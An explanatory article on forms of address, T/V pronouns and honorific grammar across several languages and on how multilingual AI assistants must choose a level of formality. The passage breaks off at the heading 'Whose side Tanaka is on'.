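# Honorifics, forms of address and politeness in multilingual AI assistants

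## What an assistant has to decide when it addresses someone

A form of address is any word used to call or refer to the listener, such as a pronoun ("you"), a name, a title or a kinship term ("uncle"). In many languages these words, and often the verb form, show how much respect or closeness the speaker is expressing, and this is hard to avoid when asking a direct question. An AI assistant writing in such a language also has to choose how much respect or closeness to express, usually with no information about the user.

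The English question "Have you sent the file?" has at least these translations in German, Japanese, Korean and Bangla (the main language of Bangladesh, also called Bengali).

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | A typical listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Hast du die Datei geschickt? | have you (familiar) the file sent | a friend or relative |
| German | Haben Sie die Datei geschickt? | have you (formal) the file sent | an adult the speaker is not close to |
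| Japanese | Fairu, okutta? | file, sent (plain) | a close friend |
| Japanese | Fairu o okurimashita ka? | file sent (polite), question | an acquaintance |
| Japanese | Fairu o o-okuri ni narimashita ka? | file sent (polite, with respect for the sender), question | a customer or superior |
| Korean | Pail bonaesseo? | file sent (intimate) | a close friend or a child |
| Korean | Pail bonaesseoyo? | file sent (polite) | a colleague of similar standing |
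| Korean | Pail bonaesyeosseoyo? | file sent (polite, with respect for the sender) | a customer or superior |
| Bangla | Tui ki file-ta pathiyechhish? | you (intimate), question, the file have sent | a close friend or sibling |
| Bangla | Tumi ki file-ta pathiyechho? | you (familiar), question, the file have sent | a peer |
| Bangla | Apni ki file-ta pathiyechhen? | you (respectful), question, the file have sent | an elder or a stranger |

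Linguists call a familiar word for "you", such as German *du*, a T form and a formal one, such as *Sie*, a V form, after Latin *tu* and *vos*. Bangla has three words where German has two. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle Bangladeshi social life, describes *apni* as the form for elders, authority figures and strangers. *Tumi* is for familiar peers and polite speech to someone junior, and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. The verb changes with the pronoun, so it still shows the level of formality when the pronoun is left out.

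The Japanese and Korean sentences have no word for "you" and express politeness in the verb. Japanese *-mashita* and Korean *-yo* are polite towards the listener, while Japanese *o-… ni nari-* and Korean *-sy-* show respect for whoever sent the file, who in this question is also the listener. Each of these is an honorific, a word or grammatical marking that expresses respect for a person.

Register is a wider notion. It is the variety of a language, such as formal or casual, that suits a kind of situation. A text can have a register without addressing anybody. For the phrase "more miniature stuff", one machine translation in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gave both the colloquial *Miniaturkram* and the neutral *Miniatursachen*. Neither word depends on the choice between *du* and *Sie*.

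A German speaker can avoid choosing between formal and informal "you" by leaving the pronoun out, as in *Wurde die Datei schon geschickt?* ("Has the file been sent yet?"). Bangla allows this too. It gets stilted over a long conversation, and it doesn't work in Japanese or Korean, because the verb at the end of the sentence still has to be plain or polite.

### Why English leaves the choice open

Standard English has dropped the familiar *thou*. Speakers can still sound formal or casual, but the "you" in "Have you sent the file?" doesn't show whether the German should be *du* or *Sie*. It also doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, which matters in German because speakers address a group of friends as *ihr*.

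An instruction in English therefore often doesn't specify which form to use. Suppose a user types "Write a polite message in German asking whether she has sent the file". Colleagues who call each other *du* can still be polite, so "polite" doesn't determine whether to use *du* or *Sie*. "Formal" would point to *Sie*, but in Japanese it would still leave open whether to show respect for the person sending the file as well as using the polite ending.

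A single sentence of English source text often contains too little information to choose a form of address, too. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (2023) gives the example of "Where are you?", which can be translated into French as *Où êtes-vous?* or *Où es-tu?* A "sir" in an earlier line, or a mention of someone's profession, may indicate which to use. Tyagi and Jung (2023), in *Machine Translation to Control Formality Features in the Target Language*, had the same problem when they trained a system to translate from English into Hindi. In Japanese, according to *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023), the right level of formality depends on social status and context, and changing it may alter more of the utterance than it would in other languages.

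*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) measured this dependence using transcripts of TED talks in English and 14 other languages. For each target language, the researchers trained a small translation model that could work with or without up to three preceding sentences. They compared the probability the model gave to each word of the human translation with and without those sentences. If *p* is the probability without them and *q* the probability with them, the score is log(*q*/*p*), which is large when a word depends on something outside its own sentence. T and V pronouns and Japanese and Korean honorifics scored high. For example, the French translation of "Your daughter? Your niece?" uses *votre* twice, and the second *votre* is much easier to predict once the first is known.

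In that example, the earlier sentences came from the translation itself, so they already contained the level of formality that a human translator had picked. The method can use such context to keep a text consistent, but it can't choose the first *votre*, because no earlier sentence shows which level to use.

One old solution is to ask the user which level of politeness to use. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an English-to-Korean system that let the user select the politeness of the output. In training, the engineers added a marker to each English sentence to show how polite its Korean counterpart was. On a small test, the system produced the requested level in 30 of 44 formal cases and 35 of 44 informal ones. Language models later began offering several options instead. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* records Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answering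 a translation request with options at different levels of formality. This works for a translation, but users are unlikely to want a list of options after every sentence of a conversation.

### Four tasks and the relationship behind each

Even for one user in one language, no single form of address or honorific is always right. An assistant does at least four jobs that call for one, and the right choice in each depends on a different relationship.

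**Addressing the user.** This relationship is between the assistant and the person typing. It is the oddest of the four because forms of address developed among people, such as shopkeepers, teachers and cousins, and there is no settled custom for a machine. A human stranger could at least see the user's face and guess their age, but the assistant may have only one line of text.

**Writing in the user's name.** When a user asks for an email to a landlord, a professor or a younger brother, the right form of address depends on the user's relationship with the recipient, not on how the assistant addresses the user. A single German reply can properly contain both familiar and formal address. The assistant might tell the user *Hier ist dein Entwurf* ("Here is your draft", with the familiar "your"), then write *Haben Sie die Datei geschickt?* ("Did you send the file?", with the formal "you") in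 the letter to Frau Weber. The user generally knows the right form, so the assistant can ask for it rather than risk a wrong guess, which the recipient will blame on the user.

**Referring to a third person.** A Korean speaker might ask a close friend *Sajangnim-i pail bonaesyeosseo?* ("Has the director sent the file?"). The *-sy-* shows respect for the director, while the bare ending shows intimacy with the friend. In the table, both markings referred to the same person. The *Polite* feature in Universal Dependencies, a project that labels grammar in the same way across languages, has separate axes for the speaker's relation to the listener and to the person mentioned. Bangla makes a similar distinction with pronouns, where an absent person is *se* or, with respect, *tini*.

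The choice of form depends on the speaker's relationship to the person mentioned. In Japanese it also depends on the listener. Humble forms, which lower the speaker's own side, extend to the actions of people in the speaker's group. When a customer calls, that group includes the speaker's boss, even though the boss ranks above the speaker inside the office. An assistant that drafts a message for the user can choose forms based on the user's relationships. When it speaks in its own voice, it has no boss or office, so it must either adopt the user's standpoint or speak as a polite outsider. These two approaches can lead to different forms for the same person, such as the user's grandmother.

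**Translating.** The right form of address depends on the relationship between the original speaker and listener. Often the user is neither of them, as when someone wants to follow a film scene between two sisters. Even if the source language marks politeness in its pronouns, the target language may use the equivalent forms differently. The linguist Helmbrecht notes in *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, that a new son-in-law in France keeps saying the formal *vous* to his mother-in-law, while a German one says the familiar *du*. Translating his *vous* as the formal German *Sie* would make the two sound more distant than they are.

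### Instructions and defaults

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. An assistant is a language model trained further to answer requests. Many people use an assistant through a product that someone else has built on it, such as a bank's help page or a homework app. The business or person who builds the product, called the developer, can write a standing instruction, which the model receives before every conversation and the user normally does not see.

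A developer's standing instruction to "address customers as *Sie*" settles only how the assistant addresses customers in German. It should not affect a birthday message that a customer wants to send to a sister. A developer who writes only "be friendly and professional" leaves the choice of pronoun open in every language the product serves, and a developer thinking in English very likely won't notice. Users can also give instructions, by asking for *du*.

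A default is what an assistant does when nobody has told it what to do. A default for vocabulary or length can sit somewhere in the middle, but the German question has to use either *du* or *Sie*. So every assistant that speaks German has a default form of address, even if no one at the company chose it, and a default that no one chose may vary from one conversation to the next.

### How many languages force the choice

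Helmbrecht's atlas chapter sorts 207 languages by how their words for "you" mark politeness. German has a two-way distinction, while Marathi, spoken in western India, has several levels, with two or more degrees of politeness above the familiar form. In languages with pronoun avoidance, polite speakers replace "you" with a title, a kinship term or some other noun. Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Japanese* lists *anata*, the "you" of many textbooks, as a word for equals and inferiors, though advertisers use it as a neutral form for readers they cannot see. According to Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Korean*, words such as "teacher" and "company president" replace the pronoun in Korean.

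The table shows Helmbrecht's counts beside those for MASSIVE, a collection of a million voice assistant requests that FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) assembled at Amazon.

| Politeness in words for "you" | World Atlas, 207 languages | MASSIVE, 51 languages |
|---|---|---|
| No distinction | 136 (66%) | 4 |
| Two-way distinction | 49 (24%) | 21 |
| Several levels | 15 (7%) | 8 |
| Pronoun avoidance | 7 (3%) | 7 |
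| No atlas data | – | 11 |

About a third of the atlas sample, 71 languages, marks politeness in one of these ways. The share is probably lower for the world as a whole. Helmbrecht warns that the sample leans towards Europe and East and Southeast Asia, where the phenomenon is common, and puts the share at roughly a quarter in a more representative subset. In that subset, avoiding pronouns is about twice as common as having several levels of politeness, but the order is reversed in the full sample, so neither ranking is very reliable. Of the 1,739 languages with data on this feature in Grambank, a larger database of grammatical features, 242 (14%) have different pronouns for different degrees of respect. All these figures cover only pronouns, so they leave out the verb endings that express most of the politeness in Japanese and Korean.

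English is normal by a count of languages, but that count gives a language with a few hundred speakers the same weight as Hindi, and assistants don't serve a representative sample of languages. FitzGerald and colleagues chose theirs partly by which ones voice assistants already supported. Of the 40 entries for which they had atlas data, 36 mark politeness in the pronoun or avoid the pronoun to be polite (Mandarin appears twice, once for each script). The other four, English, Albanian, Hebrew and Swahili, make no such distinction. The eleven entries without atlas data include at least one language that does make it, Bangla, which has three pronouns for "you".

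The dataset also shows that the choice can arise in translation even when the English doesn't require it. FitzGerald and colleagues started from English requests and paid translators to put them into the other languages. One of the sample screens for those translators has the English "can you change the light colors into dark in the house", and the French version begins *pouvez-vous*, which addresses the assistant with the V form.

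## How formal and familiar pronouns work

Ancient Latin had one pronoun for addressing a single person, *tu*. In the fourth century people began to address the Roman emperor with the plural *vos*, and later generations extended it to other powerful people. French *vous* descends from *vos*, and German and Spanish speakers later developed formal pronouns of their own. In *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), Brown and Gilman traced this history and coined the labels T for familiar pronouns and V for formal ones. They proposed that speakers choose between the two based on two kinds of relationship, which they called power and solidarity.

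### Power and solidarity

Brown and Gilman define power as the degree to which one person can control another's behaviour. It may come from strength, wealth, age, sex or an office, and it is one-sided, because two people can't both have power over each other in the same area. Between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, depending on the language, Europeans settled on an equally one-sided use of the pronouns, in which the superior said T and received V. Nobles said T to commoners and parents said T to their children, and both received V in return. Equals gave each other the same form, V in the upper classes and T in the lower classes.

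Solidarity is mutual. If A went to the same school as B, then B went to the same school as A. The similarities that count are those that make people think or behave alike, such as family, religion or profession, and normally not shoe size. The more relevant similarities two people share, the more likely they are to exchange T. People who share few of them exchange V.

At first, speakers used solidarity only to choose forms of address between equals. Once they applied it to everybody, it conflicted with power in some relationships. For example, a waiter in an unfamiliar restaurant is the customer's subordinate but also a stranger, and a parent is the child's superior but also someone the child knows very well.

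| Who speaks to whom | Form if power decides | Form if solidarity decides |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to waiter | T | V |
| Waiter to customer | V | V |
| Parent to child | T | T |
| Child to parent | V | T |

Well into the nineteenth century, speakers followed power when it conflicted with solidarity, using T for waiters and V for parents. By the 1950s they mostly followed solidarity. Brown and Gilman gave foreign students in Boston a questionnaire that covered six such relationships, including officer and soldier, and elder and younger brother. Only 11% of the French answers, 12% of the German ones and 27% of the Italian ones were still unequal in the old way. The sample was narrow, though, with 50 Frenchmen, 20 Germans and 11 Italians, all from professional families in large cities.

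Brown and Gilman linked the change to social mobility and egalitarian politics. People who don't want to display rank face to face will dislike a grammar that makes them do it in every sentence. During the French Revolution, the Committee of Public Safety condemned V as a feudal remnant and ordered everyone to say *tu*, though the old differences later returned. Power still matters in one small way, since the suggestion that both switch to T comes more gracefully from the older, richer or higher-ranking person.

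Under the old system, a 31-year-old lecturer and a 56-year-old student at a university in Vienna would each have been entitled to say T and hear V, she because of her rank and he because of his age, so they would have had to decide which mattered more. Under solidarity they only have to consider how much they have in common. In the first week that is very little, so both say *Sie*. After a year of running a reading group together, they may have enough in common for both to say *du*. Rank then matters again, because the lecturer has the right to suggest the change. Age can also still matter. Universität Wien's *Du oder Sie*, which advises teaching staff, notes that some lecturers slip into *Sie* with older students in unguarded moments, such as when chairing a discussion.

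### The German rules

*Du* takes a second-person singular verb, as in *du hast* ("you have"). *Sie* takes a third-person plural verb, so *Sie haben* sounds the same as *sie haben* ("they have"), and only the capital letter distinguishes them in writing. Anyone who changes a text from *du* to *Sie* also has to change the verbs and the possessives, for example from *dein* to *Ihr*.

Some situations are clear. *Perceptions of National and Regional Standards of Addressing in Germany and Austria* (Kretzenbacher, 2011) reports that everyone studied would say *du* to their parents and *Sie* to a police officer. *Pronominal address in German* (Kretzenbacher, Clyne and Schüpbach, 2006) describes the zone between these extremes as apparently anarchic and potentially very embarrassing. In its 72 interviews, people weighed factors that can easily conflict: relative age, emotional closeness, common ground,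 their own preferences and the habits of their circle.

German etiquette has rules about who may offer *du*. Graßl (2020), writing in the newspaper *Passauer Neue Presse*, got them from the chairman of an etiquette society. At work, the higher-ranking person offers. Between colleagues of equal rank, the older one offers if the age gap is about 15 to 20 years, and otherwise the woman does. Someone who gets an unwanted *du* can keep answering with *Sie*, and should say something if the other person hasn't noticed after the third time.

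The same expert's rule is "once *du*, always *du*". RAABE's German textbook unit *Respektvoll und angemessen verhalten* (2025) likewise warns that an offered *du* is very hard to take back. Two people say *du* to each other out of solidarity, so one who returns to *Sie* signals that they are no longer close. A woman in Leipzig told Kretzenbacher about people who had known each other in East Germany's ruling party or its youth organisation and suddenly said *Sie* when they met again. She suspected that they wanted to hide their past.

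There are exceptions that both sides understand. Two business partners who normally say *du* may say *Sie* in front of a client, and a friend who holds high office may get *Sie* while carrying out official duties. A boss who says *du* at a party may return to *Sie* the next morning, so Graßl's expert advises the employee to check which to use.

Names add further degrees of formality. Someone can use *Sie* with a first name, as in *Birgit, haben Sie die Datei geschickt?* ("Birgit, have you sent the file?"). Kretzenbacher ranks this combination as less distant than *Sie* with *Herr Müller*, which is less distant than *Sie* with *Frau Dr. Maier*. A bare surname, as in *Kommen Sie mal her, Müller!* ("Come here, Müller!"), is condescending despite the formal pronoun. Austrians sometimes combine *du* with a title, as in *Grüß dich, Herr Botschafter!* ("Hello, Mr Ambassador!"). A product team that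 has chosen *Sie* therefore still has to decide how to handle names and greetings, since some Germans associate *Hallo* mainly with *du*.

### When a company chooses for everyone

The workplace is where custom varies most clearly by region. Between 2003 and 2006, researchers interviewed about 66 people in each of three cities. Kretzenbacher gives the share who exchanged *du* with all the people in each group:

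| Exchanges *du* with | Leipzig | Mannheim | Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors | 21% | 25% | 59% |
| Colleagues | 55% | 64% | 81% |
| Clients | 6% | 5% | 10% |

A German who moves to Vienna may therefore find the new boss surprisingly informal, and a Viennese in Leipzig may seem pushy. The research assistants recruited interviewees through their social networks, and the sample has some bias towards students and the middle class, but the gap between Vienna and the two German cities is too large for the sampling to explain.

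Many employers no longer let individuals choose between formal and familiar pronouns. *Per „Du“ mit der Apothekenleitung*, a PTA IN LOVE article for pharmacy staff, quotes the German trade union federation as saying that employers have the right to decide how people address each other at work, unless a contract or works agreement covers it. However, speakers interviewed by Kretzenbacher and colleagues rejected any form of address that somebody else imposed on them.

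Kretzenbacher and Hensel-Börner, in a chapter of *Perception and Processing of Address Terms*, edited by de Hoop and Schoenmakers (2025), describe how the informal *du* came to German shops from Sweden, through IKEA and later H&M. IKEA Germany still uses *du* in all its advertising, but its staff have gone back to *Sie* with individual customers because some customers found *du* inappropriate. Unlike the *du* in an advertisement, a shop assistant's *du* is aimed at one person, who may well wonder why they are being addressed informally. An AI assistant also replies to one person, so its position is closer to the shop assistant's, even if the company's marketing department writes the style guide.

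The networking site Xing switched from *Sie* to *du* in 2020, and its chief executive said *Sie* stood for a hierarchical way of thinking. But Kretzenbacher and Hensel-Börner cite a 2021 survey of 2,017 people in which 32% liked companies to call them *du* and 48% didn't.

### French and Spanish

French *vous* is also the ordinary plural, so *vous avez envoyé le fichier* ("you have sent the file") may address one respected person or a group of friends. Brown and Gilman found that the use of T depended mainly on family membership in German and more on a shared task or fate in French. Germans were more likely than the French to say T to a grandfather or an elder brother's wife, and less likely to say it to a fellow student or fellow clerk.

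*The Terms of "You(s)"* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022) reviews later research before reporting a chatbot experiment, and gives a different account. It says that French speakers use *vous* to show everyone, including strangers, a basic level of respect, while German speakers switch to *du* sooner and mean less by it. Sixty years of social change could explain some of the disagreement. But the claim about German is too broad, because about 70% of Kretzenbacher's interviewees in Leipzig and Mannheim exchanged *Sie* with their superiors. The claim about French strangers is better supported, as De Hoop and Schoenmakers also observe that a stranger's *tu* is unusual in French and can give listeners a poor opinion of the speaker.

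The dictionary label of a Spanish pronoun, formal or familiar, may not match how people use it. *Usted* began as *vuestra merced* ("your grace") and takes a third-person verb, so "you have" is *tú tienes* or *usted tiene*. *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?* (Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues, 2023) treats *tú* as informal and *usted* as formal, which is a fair guide to Spain. In Argentina, the familiar pronoun is *vos*, which has its own verb forms (*vos tenés*), and *tú* sounds foreign. In Bogotá, close friends and married couples may call each other *usted*, and in Costa Rica, parents use it with small children.

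In Buenos Aires, *vos* is the T form, even though it comes from the same Latin word that gave the V form its letter. A developer's instruction to "address users as *tú*" is therefore sensible for Madrid but strange for Buenos Aires. Brown and Gilman had two informants from each of Spain, Argentina and Chile, far too few to study such regional differences. When addressing a group, Spaniards distinguish familiar *vosotros* from formal *ustedes*, while Latin Americans normally use *ustedes* for both.

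### Getting around the pronoun

Speakers who can't decide between the formal and familiar pronouns sometimes try to avoid both. Kretzenbacher notes that this is awkward in German because nearly every verb form that addresses the listener needs its pronoun. Still, a sign or printed form can use an infinitive, as in *Bitte hier unterschreiben* ("Please sign here"), and a speaker can ask *Wie geht's?* ("How's it going?"), which leaves out the pronoun for the listener. French has the impersonal *Il faut signer ici* ("It is necessary to sign here").

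Speakers who leave out the word for "you" still have to choose between formal and familiar if the verb agrees with it. Brown and Gilman point to the French command *Dites quelque chose* ("Say something"), which contains no pronoun but is clearly a *vous* sentence. Spanish speakers often drop subject pronouns, but the verb still distinguishes familiar *tienes* from formal *tiene* ("you have"). To avoid the choice, they have to leave the listener out of the sentence, as in *¿Se ha enviado el archivo?* ("Has the file been sent?"). German speakers can do the same with *Wurde die Datei schon geschickt?* ("Has the file been sent yet?"). This is much harder when the question is about the listener, as in "Are you coming tomorrow?"

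Another way to avoid choosing a pronoun is to address the listener in the third person. A German waiter may ask *Hat es dem Herrn geschmeckt?* ("Did the gentleman enjoy his meal?"), which avoids *Sie* but is even more deferential. Finnish speakers can do the same when they are unsure which pronoun to use. De Hoop and Schoenmakers describe a study of a Finnish series of autobiographical novels in which old acquaintances address the narrator this way because they look up to him. He finds it very unpleasant, and it makes him feel further from his former home.

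### Three words for "you"

Bangla *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* correspond closely to Hindi *aap*, *tum* and *tu*, and the Hindi verb usually changes with the pronoun too. The command "give", from respectful to intimate, is *din*, *dao* or *de* in Bangla and *dijiye*, *do* or *de* in Hindi. Hindi speakers say *tu* to God and to small children, but saying it to a stranger can be an insult.

*Tumi* is used for both peers and juniors, so someone who overhears it once can't tell which relationship the speakers have until the other person replies with *tumi* or *apni*. For the same reason, *tumi* doesn't fit well into a scheme with only two categories. Ersoy and colleagues, who classified machine-written text as formal or informal, list the verb *dao* as formal and *de* as informal. But *dao* is the form used with *tumi*, and a teenager who said it to an elderly stranger would sound disrespectful.

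Brown and Gilman had two informants from India and reported that pronoun choice in Hindi depended largely on power. An elder brother said T to a younger one and received V, and a husband did the same with his wife, although Brown and Gilman noted that progressive young couples had begun to say T to each other. They didn't distinguish *tum* from *tu*, so their account leaves out the choice Hindi speakers make between the two.

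Hindi speakers can sometimes avoid choosing a level of formality by dropping the pronoun. This works in *Fail bhej di?* ("Sent the file?") because the verb agrees with the file. In "Where are you going?" the verb agrees with the listener, so even without a pronoun the speaker has to choose between *ja rahe hain*, *ja rahe ho* and *ja raha hai* when addressing a man or boy.

### Kinship terms in place of pronouns

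Vietnamese verbs don't change form, so the difficulty is in choosing the word for "you". Speakers mostly use kinship terms, even with people who aren't relatives. "Have you sent the file yet?" is *Anh gửi tệp chưa?* to a man slightly older than the speaker, literally "Has elder brother sent the file yet?" *Anh* becomes *chị* ("elder sister") for a slightly older woman and *em* ("younger sibling") for a younger person of either sex. When addressing a man of their parents' generation, speakers may have to judge whether he is older or younger than their own father, because Vietnamese has different words for a father's older and younger brothers.

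The word for "I" depends on the same judgement. A woman who calls a man *anh* will normally call herself *em*. An assistant that did this would have to guess the user's age and gender, then choose a matching kinship term for itself. Software usually uses *bạn* ("friend") instead, which avoids the guess but can sound too casual, or like an advertisement, to an older person.

Bangla speakers combine pronoun choice with kinship terms. Sijan and colleagues explain that they call strangers *bhai* ("brother"), *apa* ("elder sister") or *chacha* ("uncle", strictly the father's brother), depending on the stranger's gender, apparent age and apparent social position. Calling an elder by name alone is often disrespectful. Some kinship terms also differ between Muslim and Hindu families, so a speaker who guesses wrong may misjudge the person's religion as well as their age.

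Afrikaans speakers do something similar with *oom* ("uncle") and *tannie* ("aunt"), which they use for people at least ten years older than themselves. A kinship term therefore reveals how old the speaker thinks the listener is. Most of the speakers in a study that de Hoop and Schoenmakers summarise considered the terms respectful. Almost nobody aged 50 or over felt old on hearing them, but those aged 18 to 29 did.

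### How the 1960 account has held up

Brown and Gilman's central claim about Europe has held up well. Of the 185 people in Kretzenbacher's data who described how they spoke to their superiors, only two reported saying V and receiving T. Bosses and employees in these cities still differ in power, but they now rarely show it by using different pronouns.

Brown and Gilman's account works less well as a forecast. They expected the familiar pronoun (T) to keep spreading once solidarity outweighed power in the choice of pronoun. But in East Germany, where *du* was standard in the ruling party and the official trade unions, this public use disappeared after the state collapsed. Some of Kretzenbacher's Leipzig interviewees missed it and associated it with more relaxed times. The account also needs adjusting for South Asia, because Bangla speakers in present-day offices and hospitals still use *apni*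 to people in authority and may not receive it in return.

The same two people can also use different forms on the same day. An East German linguist described in 1960 how a delegate would praise a speaker during a congress as *Genosse Lampertz* ("comrade Lampertz") with *du*, then address him afterwards as *Herr Professor* with *Sie*. The setting had changed from party business to private conversation, while the two men's ranks and closeness had stayed the same.

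Other choices depend more on who the speaker wants to be. A study of public signs in Mannheim, which de Hoop and Schoenmakers cite, found that activists used *du* to appeal to young and open-minded readers they had never met. Naomi Truan's chapter in the collection *You can say you to me* (2026) is about how the wrong form can make someone on social media look like "a boomer or a Karen". Brown and Gilman recognized this too. They interviewed a French nobleman who had only ever said T to his childhood nurse, because his democratic surroundings kept him from saying it to subordinates and his royalism kept him from saying it to equals. But they treated such choices as style, added to a basic meaning fixed by the relationship.

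Later researchers place more emphasis on how speakers and listeners shape a form's meaning. Dutch schools teach that a text shouldn't mix familiar *jij* with formal *u*. When the linguist Suzanne Aalberse asked Dutch secondary school students about mixing, most had never noticed it, and about a third thought it wrong, sloppy or weird. A few considered it a style of its own, friendly and respectful at once. Some liked company emails that began with *jij* and closed with *u*. In Belgium, *jij* is more formal than in the Netherlands because Belgians have another familiar pronoun, *gij*, for everyday use.

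Even careful native speakers often find more than one pronoun acceptable in the same situation. Sijan and colleagues had Bangladeshi annotators label 590 situations, each described by the people, place and purpose of the conversation. The annotators accepted two pronouns in 157 of them, more than a quarter.

### Why no form is neutral

An English speaker who isn't sure how formally to address someone can put off the decision. Brown and Gilman give the example of a new PhD who feels odd calling former teachers by their first names but doesn't want to go on saying "Professor". For a while the graduate can just say "you", because English has no alternative pronoun that would make "you" sound formal or familiar. A German listener knows that a speaker who says *Sie* could have said *du*, so *Sie* always carries some information.

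The effect of the German familiar *du* or formal *Sie* depends on what the listener expected. The YouTuber Rezo, whom Graßl quotes, argued in 2020 that *du* is the convention on social media, so many users find *Sie* needlessly distant and therefore impolite. Saying *du* to a police officer, however, can lead to a fine for insult. Using *Sie* doesn't guarantee respect. In 1984 the Green politician Joschka Fischer used it when he called the man presiding over the German parliament an arsehole.

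A form between intimacy and respect can also cause offence. European Portuguese *você* is nominally the V form opposite *tu*. In 2020 the football coach Jorge Jesus was reprimanded in court for addressing a prosecutor as *você* instead of *Senhora Procuradora* ("Madam Prosecutor"). The linguist Rita Faria concludes that *você* is a neutral form. It still caused offence because the occasion called for visible respect. The public was divided, and some commenters thought the demand for a title had no place in an egalitarian country.

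Starting with *Sie* still has a practical advantage. Sven Müller of the Gesellschaft für deutsche Sprache, a German language society, told Graßl that he tends to do so outside private life, even with much younger people, because one can always switch to *du* later. Switching back to *Sie* is harder, so *Sie* is the more cautious choice among strangers, though listeners do notice it. Graßl's etiquette expert, who recommends *Sie* from the age of 16, admits that it would sound comical in a skateboard shop.

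## How Japanese, Korean and Javanese grammar encodes respect

A German speaker who says *Sie* shows respect only to the listener. Japanese, Korean and Javanese speakers also choose, separately, how much respect to show the people they talk about. Addressee honorifics mark respect for the listener, and referent honorifics mark respect for a person mentioned in the sentence. The two are easiest to tell apart when the sentence is about somebody other than the listener.

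### Japanese, layer by layer

Suppose somebody called Tanaka is coming tomorrow. The right Japanese sentence depends on who Tanaka is, who is speaking and who is listening. (*Ashita* is "tomorrow", and *ga* marks the subject.)

| Sentence | Word for word | A typical speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Ashita Tanaka-san ga kuru | tomorrow Tanaka (-san) come (plain) | an employee to a close colleague |
| Ashita Tanaka-san ga kimasu | tomorrow Tanaka (-san) come (polite) | an employee to someone in another department |
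| Ashita Tanaka-san ga irassharu | tomorrow Tanaka (-san) come (respectful, plain) | an employee to a close colleague, about a senior manager |
| Ashita Tanaka-san ga irasshaimasu | tomorrow Tanaka (-san) come (respectful, polite) | an employee to someone in another department, about a senior manager |
| Ashita Tanaka-sama ga irasshaimasu | tomorrow Tanaka (-sama) come (respectful, polite) | a hotel receptionist to the duty manager, about a guest |
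| Ashita Tanaka ga mairimasu | tomorrow Tanaka (no title) come (humble, polite) | an employee to a client, about the employee's own manager |
| Ashita Tanaka ga ukagaimasu | tomorrow Tanaka (no title) visit (humble, polite) | the same employee, when Tanaka is going to the client's office |

The ending *-masu* shows politeness to the listener, regardless of who Tanaka is. *Desu* does the same after a noun or adjective, as in *Tanaka-san desu* ("It's Tanaka"). *Irassharu* replaces *kuru* ("come") to show respect for Tanaka, the subject. It also replaces the verbs for "go" and "be", so a listener sometimes has to work out from context which is meant.

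Most verbs have no special respectful word, so speakers put them into the frame *o-… ni naru*, which turns *yomu* ("read") into *o-yomi ni naru*, or add the lighter ending *-(r)areru*. A few verbs, including *shippai suru* ("fail"), don't fit the frame. Using both the frame and the ending gives *o-yomi ni narareru*, which marks respect twice. Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs (文化審議会) notes in its official guidelines on honorifics, *敬語の指針* (2007), that people generally consider such doubling inappropriate, though custom has made a few doubled forms acceptable.

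Japanese schools usually teach three kinds of honorific: respectful, humble and polite. The Council splits the humble kind in two, because *ukagau* and *mairu* express different kinds of respect even though both can mean "go". *Ukagau* honours the person the action is directed towards, so that person must merit the honour. "I'm going to my teacher's" works with *ukagaimasu*, but "I'm going to my little brother's" sounds odd because the verb would honour the brother. *Mairimasu* works in both sentences because it is a courtesy to the listener. By the definitions above, *ukagau* is a referent honorific and *mairu* is an addressee honorific.

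Two further facts fit this analysis. A speaker can tell a friend *Ashita sensei no tokoro ni ukagau* ("I'm visiting my teacher tomorrow") with a plain ending because the respect goes to the teacher, but *mairu* with a plain ending sounds unnatural because the speaker would be both courteous and casual to the same listener. People also use *mairu* in *Basu ga mairimashita* ("The bus has come"), where it expresses courtesy to the people waiting rather than humility about the bus.

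The regular humble frame is *o-… suru*, as in *o-todoke shimasu* ("I'll deliver it to you"). It closely resembles the respectful frame, and confusing the two reverses who is above whom. A shop assistant who wants to know whether a customer will carry a purchase home should ask *O-mochi ni narimasu ka?* The similar *O-mochi shimasu ka?* uses the humble frame, so it is wrong for the customer's action, though it would be a good way to offer to carry the bag. The Council also objects to telling a visitor *Tonari no madoguchi de ukagatte kudasai* ("Please ask at the next window"), because *ukagau*, which can also mean "ask", is humble and here honours the staff at the window instead of the visitor.

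The Japanese prefix *o-* does not always honour someone. In *o-sake* ("sake") it only makes the word more refined, which is why the Council puts such words in a class of their own. In *o-tegami* ("letter"), the same prefix is humble in *sensei e no o-tegami* ("a letter to the teacher") but respectful in *sensei kara no o-tegami* ("a letter from the teacher").

### Titles instead of "you"

The Japanese suffix *-san* follows a surname or given name and suits most adults of either sex, including many superiors. *-Sama* is more deferential and is typically used for customers and on envelopes. Speakers don't add either suffix to their own names. A job title can replace the name, as when an employee addresses a department head as *buchō*.

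Speakers also often use these words instead of "you", since *anata* is risky with a superior. *Tanaka-san wa ashita irasshaimasu ka?* means "Are you coming tomorrow?" when said to Tanaka and can mean "Is Tanaka coming tomorrow?" when said to someone else, with no difference in grammar.

In Japanese, a request to a professor differs from the same request to a friend in several places. For *Cross-cultural multimodal politeness*, Idemaru, Winter and Brown (2019) had Japanese speakers read requests aloud, including one to borrow a book. To a professor, "Could I borrow yours?" is *Sensei no o kashite itadakenai deshō ka*, literally something like "Could I not humbly receive the lending of the teacher's?" To a friend, it is the friend's name followed by *no, kashite moraenai?* The professor's version replaces ordinary *morau* ("receive") with humble *itadaku* and adds a polite ending. Neither version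 contains a word for "you".

Idemaru and colleagues found that deferential Japanese was quieter and breathier, with less variation in pitch and loudness, and that listeners could recognise the deference from the voice alone. Deferential Korean showed the same pattern and was also lower in pitch. A voice assistant could therefore use the correct verb endings and still sound wrong.

### Whose side Tanaka is on

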